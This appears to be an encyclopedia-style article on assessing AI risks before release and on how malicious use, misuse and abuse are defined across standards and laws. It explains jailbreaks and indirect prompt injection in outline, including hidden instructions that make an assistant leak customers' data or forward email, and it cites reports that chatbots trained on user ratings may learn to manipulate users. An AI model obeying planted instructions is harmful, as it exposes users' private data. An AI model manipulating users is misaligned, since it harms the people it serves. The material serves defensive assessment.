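# Pre-deployment risk assessment of AI systems and the distinction between malicious use, misuse and abuse

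## What is assessed before an AI system is released

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, an organisation establishes, before putting an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use, what harm the system could do, how likely and serious that harm would be, what would reduce it, and whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Makers of medicines, aircraft and chemicals have long done something similar. Assessing AI is more complicated because a single general-purpose system can draft a letter, debug a program and answer a medical question, for people its makers don't know.

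Malicious use is the deliberate use of a working AI system to harm someone. Misuse is any use outside the system's intended purpose, whether or not the user means harm. Abuse is attacking or manipulating the system itself so that it acts against its operator, its users or others. Laws, companies and researchers use all three terms in conflicting ways.

### Models and systems

A model is the trained network at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, tools such as web search, and often filters that block harmful requests or replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

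An assessor can get opposite results depending on whether they test a model or the product built on it. If a model can explain how to make a poison, but the product's filter catches every such request, a test of the model alone will correctly show a dangerous ability and a test of the product will correctly show none. Other parts of a product can also add danger. A model on its own can only describe how to place an order online, but a system that gives it a browser and a stored payment card can place one. Because many products often use the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, including products whose makers never looked for it.

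### Developers, deployers, users and third parties

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a website chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and repeat prescriptions, using a model rented from an AI company. The AI company is the developer. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The customer typing a question is the user. If the customer gives medicine to a child based on the chatbot's answer, the child is an affected third party, who neither used the system nor agreed to its use.

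Legal definitions are similar, with some differences. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act calls the first role "provider", which includes a body that has a system made for it and puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain could therefore be both a provider and a deployer. The customer at home is neither, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

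These parties know different things about the risks. According to *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI guidance that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, a developer often has no information about how others will use its system, and a deployer may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. A sound assessment needs both the AI company's knowledge of how often its model invents facts and the chain's knowledge that many of its customers are elderly and take several drugs. It must also cover people other than the users, because, as NIST points out, the people a system harms are not always the people who use it.

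### Hazard, incident and risk

The most widely shared vocabulary for harm from AI comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

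- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. If the pharmacy's chatbot doubles a dose and a pharmacist notices in time, the error is a hazard, but if the customer takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. The label doesn't depend on the user's intent, because Perset and Aranda count both intentional and unintentional misuse as "use".

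Before release, the only incidents to study are usually those of earlier or similar systems, so the assessor works mainly with hazards and has to judge the risk each one poses. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the AI Act and NIST define it in nearly the same way. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to the definitions, gives the example of a chemical plant. The risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area, because the consequences would be worse.

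None of these definitions specifies how to combine the two quantities. The simplest way is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of injuring ten thousand then both give an expected 0.01 injuries. Many people would accept the first risk but refuse the second, so the product alone cannot determine what is acceptable. For AI, the numbers are seldom available. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Some developers instead use a risk matrix, a grid that ranks each hazard by its rough likelihood and impact. NIST cautions that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either low or high.

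### The steps of an assessment

Organisations divide the work into different numbers of parts. NIST has four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, has six stages. The underlying order is much the same, and the pharmacy's chatbot can illustrate it.

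The assessor records which model the system runs on, what tools and data it can reach, who will have access, and what it is for. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and promotional material. If a provider advertises a chatbot as a place to ask anything about your medicines, it will struggle to argue later that a question about dosage fell outside the intended purpose.

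Two common methods of **identifying hazards** are threat modelling, which traces step by step how a harm could come about, and taxonomies, which are ready-made lists of harms to check against. Experts and the people a system will affect can add harms missing from the lists. For the chatbot, a first search might identify three hazards. A parent asks how much painkiller a child can have and is given the wrong dose. Someone planning to poison a relative asks which drugs are dangerous together. An attacker uploads a document with hidden instructions that make the chatbot disclose other customers' prescriptions.

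Assessors **estimate likelihood and severity** using evidence that includes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and red-teaming, in which testers make organised attempts to get a system to produce or assist harm, so that they find its weaknesses before others do. For the parent's question, the assessor wants an error rate on realistic questions and a pharmacologist's view of what the typical error would do to a child. An error rate is of little use for the attacker's document, because an attacker will keep trying until something works.

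**Add safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The chain might pass every dosage question to a human pharmacist and cut the chatbot's access to other customers' records. The AI company will have a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its model, and will enforce it through contracts, filters and account bans. Bengio and colleagues use the term "defence-in-depth" for layering several independent safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Independence matters because two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. A cleverly worded request that gets past the first filter may well get past the second for the same reason.

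**Residual risk** is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Estimating it requires reassessing the hazards with those safeguards switched on. NIST wants providers to document residual risks because this forces them to think through the consequences of deployment and informs users of the risks they face.

The decision to release a system depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance, but it holds that if a risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage it. It also considers trying to remove all risk counterproductive. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism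 for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

Developers of large models commonly publish a system card, which describes how they trained and tested a system and what its known limits are.

**Monitor.** A system can behave differently in ordinary use than in a laboratory, and some risks appear only when the system or its surroundings change. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever they materially change the training data, the tools a model can use or how they release it. If the chain later lets its chatbot renew prescriptions by itself, it will need to repeat most of the earlier work.

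### Forms of release

Monitoring is of little use unless someone can still act on its findings, and whether they can depends on how the system was released.

The narrowest form of release is internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the system. This still counts as deployment, though outsiders usually learn little about it. The next narrowest is release to a limited group of partners, which became a prominent practice for the strongest models in 2026. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the US administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In September, Google held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

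A wider form of release is public access through the developer's servers, using an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Millions of people may use the model, but the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, close an account, add a filter overnight or turn the model off, which prevents further harm but does not undo harm that has already happened. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

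The widest form of release is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". This greatly benefits less wealthy researchers and firms, who can study the model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending private data to anyone. But the developer can no longer shut the model down. The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which takes out of service the copies that others already have. A developer can delete its own download page and hosting sites can remove the files, which will deter casual wrongdoers, but people who already have copies can still run them, alter them and pass them on. Fixes reach only those who choose to install them. Most safeguards are also lost, because filters and account bans work on the developer's servers. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in the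 weights, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

A closed model could be in the same position if it were stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Developers can move through these forms of release in order and learn from each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual release that starts with a few chosen deployers on a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in similar stages, first to vetted security partners, then to a broader public and API customers, and only after further safety evaluation as downloadable weights. Developers can correct mistakes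 at every stage but the last, so an assessment of open weights has to be right the first time. It also has to cover the altered versions that other people will make, as well as the original model.

One dispute is about how to classify harms. The parent, the poisoner and the attacker all threaten someone's health or privacy through the same chatbot, but a safeguard that stops one may not stop the others, and it is far from obvious that the same party should be responsible for all three. The other dispute is about which harms developers and deployers should look for before release, how hard they should look, and what they should have to show before anyone outside can use the system.

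## How malicious use, misuse and abuse are told apart

Specialists disagree about whether "misuse" covers all of the following: a parent who believes a chatbot's mistake, a poisoner who asks a chatbot for help, and an attacker who targets a pharmacy's chatbot. Researchers on human error, security researchers and European lawmakers took up "misuse" and related terms for different purposes and give them conflicting meanings. A developer that reports having "tested for misuse" may have checked whether its chatbot helps poisoners but not whether parents believe its mistakes.

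### Overreliance and careless automation

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. A pilot who stops checking the instruments because the autopilot has always worked is misusing it in this sense, as is the parent who trusts the chatbot's dose, though neither intends harm. Parasuraman and Riley found that monitoring depends on people's workload, on how reliable and consistent the automation is, and on how clearly it shows its state. Better technology doesn't always help, because people have little reason to keep checking a machine that is almost always right.

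They called the opposite failure "disuse", the neglect of automation that could have helped. False alarms commonly cause it, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a pharmacy's software catches every dangerous combination of drugs and wrongly flags 1% of safe prescriptions. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the software will correctly flag 100 out of 100,000 prescriptions and wrongly flag 999. About nine in ten alarms will be false, so a busy pharmacist will soon start clicking past them all.

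Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean designers automating functions, or managers introducing automation, without due regard for the people who have to work with it. This can cause misuse. If the pharmacy chain cuts staff because the chatbot now answers questions, the remaining pharmacist may be too busy to check its answers. Security researchers later gave "abuse" almost the reverse meaning, in which the maker of the system is often the victim.

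### AI as a tool and AI as a target

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined malicious use "loosely", as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered both people who use AI for this purpose and people who compromise an existing AI system. Malicious use therefore includes a criminal using a synthetic voice to pose as a bank manager and a saboteur corrupting a driverless car's training data.

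They judged harm from the victim's point of view, and their examples include surveillance and repression by states. On this reading, an official who sincerely believes in a repressive policy can still be a malicious user. They used "misuse" more broadly, to include unintentional forms such as algorithmic bias. For example, a bank would be misusing AI if its lending model unintentionally disfavoured certain neighbourhoods.

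*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol, distinguishes malicious "uses" of AI from malicious "abuses". In malicious uses, criminals employ AI to further their attacks, for instance by automating them or improving malware. In malicious abuses, criminals attack existing AI systems to break or circumvent them, for instance by hacking a smart home assistant.

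Some examples given by Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol are hard to classify under their own distinction. DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers, is a malicious program that stays encrypted until a neural network inside it recognises the intended victim's computer from clues such as location, sound and video. The three organisations introduce it as an example of subverting existing AI systems, but the AI in DeepLocker is the attacker's own tool, which makes it a "use" by their definition. In another demonstration, researchers trained an AI agent to alter malicious files until antivirus software based on machine learning no longer detected them, so one AI system was the tool and another was the target. An assessor therefore has to specify which system the classification refers to. In a pre-deployment assessment, this is normally the system awaiting release.

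*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2022), a review of research and incidents, contains a longer typology built on the same pair of words. It has four types of malicious use:

- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or secrets
- misinformation and fake news
- hacking
- autonomous weapon systems

It also has four types of malicious abuse:

- integrity attacks, which make a system behave wrongly
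- membership inference attacks, which reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data
- algorithmic trading
- "unintended AI outcomes"

It is hard to see how an unintended outcome can be malicious. The review may include this entry because it starts from the vulnerabilities of AI models, and a weakness that an attacker can exploit can also cause harm by accident.

### Departure from the intended purpose

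Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which providers of high-risk systems must by law consider. The 2021 draft, quoted in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), applied the term to any use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The final text has nearly the same wording and adds that the other systems may be AI systems. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and the user's intent makes no difference. If the pharmacy chain offers its chatbot only for opening hours and repeat prescriptions, the parent's and the poisoner's questions are both reasonably foreseeable misuse if the chain could have expected them.

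This definition is practical because it doesn't require knowing a user's intent, but it also covers harmless and even welcome behaviour. For example, a teacher might use a legal translation tool to simplify a history text, which is outside the tool's purpose but does some good. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to look for beneficial uses beyond the intended one, partly because a use in a more sensitive setting can raise the overall risk of a system that seemed harmless.

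The definition also leaves out harm that someone does while using a product exactly as advertised. How much it leaves out depends on how the provider states the product's purpose. If a company sells a general-purpose assistant for "any task", almost nothing departs from its purpose. Companies deal with this by listing forbidden uses such as fraud, so a fraudulent email falls outside the purpose even though the assistant is meant for writing emails.

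In their guidance, Barrett and colleagues use "misuse case" and "abuse case" interchangeably for any way an adversary or an ordinary user could misuse a system, maliciously or by accident. They took this usage from software security, where one measure often protects against both malicious and accidental misuse. A program that accepts only inputs meeting set criteria, for example, will reject an attacker's disguised command as well as a customer's typing error. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that other sources define the terms more narrowly by intent, and they let teams separate accidental cases from malicious ones as long as the teams consider both. They keep the security researchers' distinction, though not the vocabulary, by asking developers to record whether each case is a way to attack the AI system or a way to attack someone else with it.

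### Changes in official wording

Official bodies haven't settled how to distinguish malicious use, misuse and abuse, and NIST has changed its terms between editions of its classification of attacks on AI. The 2024 edition added "abuse violations" to three older classes, which cover attacks on a system's availability, its integrity and privacy (NIST, 2024). An abuse violation occurs when an attacker repurposes a generative AI system's intended use for their own objectives. Examples include promoting hate speech and producing malicious code, which Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol would call malicious uses because the attacker uses the AI as a tool.

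When NIST announced that edition in January 2024, it described abuse attacks differently, as inserting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI system then absorbs. The AI is the target in that description, so NIST had used "abuse" both for attacks on AI systems and for the use of AI to cause harm, two things that others use the word to distinguish.

The next edition of the classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), replaced the "abuse" category with "misuse enablement". Its index uses the term "misuse violations", and NIST's announcement uses "misuse attacks". The word "abuse" appears only among the keywords on the opening pages. The category's meaning also changed. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A common method is a jailbreak,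 a request worded to get past the model's training to refuse.

The two editions would classify the same behaviour differently. A criminal who asks an unrestricted model for a fraudulent email commits an abuse violation under the 2024 definition, but this is not misuse enablement under the 2025 definition because the criminal had no restriction to get round. In the 2024 edition, abuse also includes an experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In the 2025 edition, forcing a system to produce a falsehood the attacker wants fits the definition of an integrity violation.

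Vassilev and colleagues had a good reason for the change. Attackers use much the same techniques to get round restrictions, whatever they want afterwards, so engineers can classify the techniques without first agreeing on which outputs are harmful. An assessor still has to decide which outputs are harmful, and classifying attacks by technique does not help with that.

The International AI Safety Report has consistently used "malicious use" as the name of a risk category, both in the interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and in the 2026 edition. In the latter, Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. They do not define misuse. They mostly use the word for deliberate acts such as producing scam content, but they also write of "malicious misuse", which would be redundant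 if all misuse were malicious.

Bengio and colleagues' categories do not fit their definition neatly. Their chapter on malicious use discusses people who become dependent on AI companions, and users who took their own lives after long conversations with chatbots, although investigations into those deaths are continuing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of these harms are unintentional. They appear to have included them because the same persuasive ability can help a criminal manipulate a victim and encourage a lonely user to keep talking to a companion app.

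### Four questions for sorting a case

The rival definitions turn on four questions:

- Who acts? It may be the user, the deployer, the developer or an outsider who never opens the product.
- Does that person mean harm?
- Is the AI system the tool or the target?
- Does the use depart from the intended purpose?

Malicious use depends mainly on the person's intent, misuse on the provider's stated purpose, and abuse on whether someone attacks the AI system itself. A single case can therefore have several of these labels or none. Misuse by someone who means no harm is called good-faith misuse.

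| Case | Who acts | Means harm? | Tool or target? | Outside the intended purpose? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent follows a pharmacy chatbot's advice on a child's dose | User | No | Tool | Yes, if the chain offers it only for opening hours and repeat prescriptions | Good-faith misuse |
| A fraudster clones a voice to authorise a bank transfer | User | Yes | Tool | Yes, if the provider forbids impersonation | Malicious use and misuse |
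| A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot and obtains malware | User | Yes | Target, then tool | Yes | Abuse, then malicious use; misuse throughout |
| A hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant send a reader's emails to a stranger | Outsider | Yes | Target, then tool | Yes | Abuse, then malicious use; misuse throughout |
| A suicidal user gets worse during a long chat with a companion app | User | Not to others | Tool | No, if the company sells it for emotional conversation | None |
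| A stalker finds a former partner's address with a people-search tool | User | Yes | Tool | No | Malicious use |
| A police force uses lawful face-recognition software to identify everyone at a protest | Deployer | Disputed | Tool | No, if the maker sells it for identifying people in crowds | Malicious use, if the aim is to intimidate |
| A hospital introduces an AI tool for ranking patients by urgency and leaves nurses no time to check it | Deployer | No | Tool | No | None, though "abuse" to Parasuraman and Riley |

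The case of a suicidal user shows that the three terms don't cover everything. If the company sells a companion app for emotional conversation, a person in despair who talks to it for hours is using it as intended. The person isn't malicious and hasn't attacked anything. This is ordinary use with a terrible result, and an assessor who looks only for malicious use, misuse and abuse will miss it. If the product is a coding assistant, the same conversation is good-faith misuse. If the user invents a story to get past the app's safety rules, the act is technically the same as the criminal's jailbreak, and Vassilev and colleagues would classify it the same way, even though this user is the one who most needs protection.

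The stalker, by contrast, clearly means harm but uses the product for its normal function. The provider can add a rule against stalking, which formally makes the search misuse. But the rule alone prevents little, because the tool works the same way for the stalker as for someone looking for a lost cousin. An assessor who lists only departures from the intended purpose could miss this case, although it is among the easiest to foresee.

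In a **hidden instruction** attack, the attacker is not the person using the assistant. The user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of a web page. The attacker wrote the page, put an instruction to the assistant in it, and may never have used the assistant. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to process in the same stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack can also spread. NIST describes an email assistant that reads a malicious message and then sends messages carrying the same instruction to other people's assistants. An assessor needs to examine both steps, because the assistant is first attacked and then used to attack others. A safeguard might stop the model from obeying the hidden instruction or from sending email without the user's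 approval.

**The police force** is hard to classify because people disagree about what counts as harm. The force may say it is protecting the public, while protesters may say it is frightening people away from lawful assembly. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, so by their standard this could be malicious use. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol write about criminals, so their definition doesn't cover a force acting within the law. An assessor can record the risk to protesters without settling the force's motives, because the OECD's definition of an AI incident counts a violation of human rights as a harm whatever its cause.

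### How the questions fare on recorded harms

Eight chosen cases can't show whether these distinctions hold for AI risks in general. The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue by Slattery and colleagues (2024), covers a much wider range of risks described in published classifications. They coded each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They used a separate category when the source left intent unclear, so a published description of a risk doesn't always settle whether anyone means harm. The entries are experts' descriptions rather than events, so the catalogue shows how people write about these risks, not how often anyone meant harm.

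*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) draws on about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It divides the tactics into those that exploit what generative AI can do and those that compromise the systems themselves, which matches the question of whether AI is the tool or the target. Exploitation was much more common, especially the imitation of real people, and most of it needed little technical skill. The paper also describes uses that were neither openly malicious nor clearly against the tools' rules, such as politicians addressing voters in languages they didn't speak without disclosing the use of AI. Such cases have no label under the four questions, although many voters would want to know that AI was used.

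Marchal and colleagues' collection is now mainly of historical interest. It ended before assistants that browse the web and act for their users were widespread, and those assistants give outsiders many more chances to plant hidden instructions. The collection also depended on what journalists noticed, and the researchers were looking for deliberate misuse, so it cannot show how common good-faith mistakes were.

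More recent evidence confirms that deliberate harm is widespread, but nobody can yet state with confidence what share of AI harm comes from malice, error or attacks on the systems. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In a survey they cite of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made fake intimate images of them. But they also found that most evidence on harmful AI-generated content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and that victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment.

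### Does sorting by intent hide design faults?

Critics of sorting by intent object that it draws attention to users and away from developers. Parasuraman and Riley had already shown that an operator's overreliance may begin with a designer's decision. More recently, Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots that developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. They also report that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common method, may reward it for manipulating users. Classifying the resulting harms as "misuse" makes the user seem at fault for a developer's choice.

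The objection holds even where someone clearly means harm. Schools have reported students using "nudify" apps to make fake sexual images of classmates. Sorting by the student's intent may well label this "malicious use", which is true but leaves out that the app did what its maker built it to do. Similarly, whoever writes a hidden instruction is to blame for it, but the attack succeeds only because developers gave access to private emails to a model that cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the text of a web page.

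Defenders of the distinction reply that safeguards against an adversary differ from safeguards against error. An adversary is trying to defeat the safeguard and can try many times, while someone who makes an honest mistake usually isn't trying to defeat it. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in 100. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and after 500 attempts the chance is above 99%. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

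The same safeguard can also work for one group and fail for the other. A watermark, a signal embedded in AI-generated content to show where it came from, helps people who would otherwise mistake a fake video for a real one, but Bengio and colleagues report that skilled actors can remove it. Simple warnings have limited value even for honest viewers. In one study they cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Closing an account may be right for a fraudster but dangerous for a suicidal user, who could lose a conversation when they most need it.

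This reply is persuasive about the choice of safeguards, but it has two limits. Some safeguards, such as Barrett and colleagues' example of checking inputs, work against both malice and error. Also, an assessor can specify intent in a scenario, but a deployed system can seldom observe it. A worried carer and a poisoner may type the same question about which drugs are dangerous together, and the chatbot has to answer both the same way unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

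The reply also doesn't answer the objection about design, because knowing that an attacker is malicious doesn't explain why the attack was possible. An assessor can use intent to decide how hard to test a safeguard and still examine the product's design in every case. For the document with hidden instructions, the assessor would assume that the attacker will keep trying, and would also ask why a chatbot that answers one customer's questions could read another customer's prescriptions.

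## The view that AI should be assessed like any other product

Product-safety engineers consider how a design will hold up with careful, careless and malicious users. A chair maker knows that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs. Chairs aren't intended for this, and the instructions may forbid it, but a competent maker still checks whether the chair tips over. EU legislators and international standards bodies take the same approach to AI, and Barrett and colleagues recommended it to NIST. On this view, a maker must plan for how people will really use its product, even if a warning or the terms of use prohibit some of those uses.

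The main argument is that a product's maker is usually best placed to prevent harm. It decides what the product can do, hears from all its customers and can often fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas each user sees only their own use. Acting early is also cheaper. Barrett and colleagues want developers to look for unintended uses while still planning a system, before anyone markets products built on it.

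The argument is even stronger when the victim isn't the user. Terms of use are an agreement between a provider and its customer. If a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an image generator and asks for a nude, his promise to obey the terms doesn't protect her, and she has never seen them. Only the tool's design, or a check built into it, can prevent it from making the picture.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers receives each request and produces each picture, so it has a chance to refuse every time, whereas a knife maker has no way of knowing what a customer is cutting. The common retort that nobody blames a knife maker for a stabbing therefore works much better for a model whose weights anyone can download.

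### Design, guard, warn

The method comes from two international standards that weren't written with AI in mind. ISO/IEC Guide 51 provides guidance for standards committees on safety in any kind of product, and ISO 12100 applies the same reasoning to machinery. The designer first sets out the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. Examples of such misuse in ISO 12100 include lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way through a job, pressure to keep a machine running, and the behaviour of children.

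The designer then decides whether the risk from each hazard is tolerable. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, so a risk can become intolerable even though the product hasn't changed. Where a risk is too high, ISO 12100 sets an order of remedies, which a paper shredder can illustrate:

- **Design the hazard out.** The maker makes the slot too narrow for a child's finger.
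- **Guard against what remains.** A switch stops the motor when someone lifts the lid.
- **Warn about the rest.** A label tells people to keep ties and long hair away from the blades.

The designer repeats the assessment after each change, because a remedy can create a new hazard.

The order reflects how much each remedy depends on people. A narrow slot protects even a toddler who can't read a warning. A cut-out switch works until somebody tapes it down, and a label works only if people read it, understand it and remember it. Under ISO 12100, a designer therefore can't substitute a warning for a safer design or a guard.

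AI fits this scheme imperfectly. The width of a slot is physically fixed, but training a model to refuse harmful requests only creates a tendency, which a jailbreak may overcome. Refusal training is therefore closer to a guard, even though developers do it while building the model. Developers more often design a hazard out of an AI product by leaving something out of the surrounding system, such as a tool, a feature or a connection to other people's data. The machinery examples also concern people who are careless or hurried. An AI assessor must also consider people who are hostile and patient, which requires the methods of security engineers.

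### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses both inherited terms, "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. A provider that describes an image editor as "for retouching photographs" is therefore responsible for more intended uses than one that writes "for adults retouching their own photographs at home". Foreseeable misuse under Article 3(13) includes interaction with other AI systems, so the provider might have to expect another company's AI agent to send the editor thousands of requests with no person checking the results.

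Article 9 turns these definitions into a duty for "high-risk" systems. One group of these is AI for sensitive areas. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a March 2026 press release from the European Parliament, lists these areas as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The other group is AI that performs a safety function in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

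The current text of *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after release, and adopt measures in response. The order of remedies closely follows ISO 12100. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

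The Act's drafting leaves some doubt about whether providers must address foreseeable misuse. The clause on adopting measures refers only to risks that arise in intended use, so a provider reading it alone could evaluate foreseeable misuse and then do nothing about it. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce all the risks it identified and evaluated. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 65*, also says there should be measures for both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets the duty to include assessing use by a malicious actor. The broader reading is more convincing because it would be odd to require providers to evaluate misuse but never to act on the evaluation.

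The duty is limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes interpreting the requirements through proportionality and the state of the art, so that what a provider must do depends partly on what good practice can achieve. This is sensible, but it means that a provider can't know in advance exactly how much it must do.

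Providers don't yet have to comply with Article 9. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty for years if it doesn't significantly change the design.

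### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42005 add

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to AI of any kind. Under its "map" function, organisations are meant to record a system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the settings in which people will use it, and its good and bad effects on individuals, communities and society. Barrett and colleagues turned this into working instructions. Product, policy and user-experience staff look for beneficial uses with help from sales staff, and for misuses with help from security staff. They repeat the search for misuse at every major stage of development and at least once a year. The organisation decides whether to forbid each category of use they find or allow it with controls.

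Barrett and colleagues also point out that insurers and courts may expect a developer to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. Voluntary guidance can therefore have some force even where no law requires it.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. The assessor documents intended and unintended uses, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and what could happen if the system fails or someone misuses it. Machinery standards mostly concern injury to people near the machine, but an AI impact assessment also has to consider people far away, such as someone whose only connection with the product is that her face is in a photograph.

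### An image-editing assistant

Suppose a company plans to launch an assistant that edits photographs from typed instructions and stores customers' pictures on its servers. The company markets the assistant to people retouching their own photographs. The assistant probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the company can still use the inherited method. The ratings below are rough judgements of likelihood and severity before any safeguards.

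| Use | Initial rating | Remedies, in order of preference | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user retouches their own photographs (intended use) | Harm likely but minor, such as a spoiled picture | Design: always keep the original | Low; accept |
| A driver sharpens a blurred picture of a car and sends it to an insurer as evidence (good-faith misuse) | Occasional; serious, because the tool may invent a number plate | Design: make "sharpen" unable to invent letters, numbers or faces. Guard: attach a record of edits to the file. Warn: show a notice when the user saves the picture | Moderate; a screenshot loses the record, and the insurer may not check it |
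| A user makes a sexualised image of a real person (malicious use) | Almost certain to occur; very serious | Design: leave out edits that remove clothing or expose bodies. Guard: check both the request and the finished picture, and act quickly on reports. Warn: state the rule and the penalty | High until tests show that ordinary users can't get such pictures; delay the feature |
| A hidden instruction in an uploaded file makes the assistant reveal another customer's picture (abuse) | Uncommon at first, then repeated if it works; serious | Design: give each session access to one customer's files only. Guard: block attempts to send pictures elsewhere. Warn: of little use, since the user can't see the instruction | Low for other customers; the attacker may still reach the uploader's own pictures |

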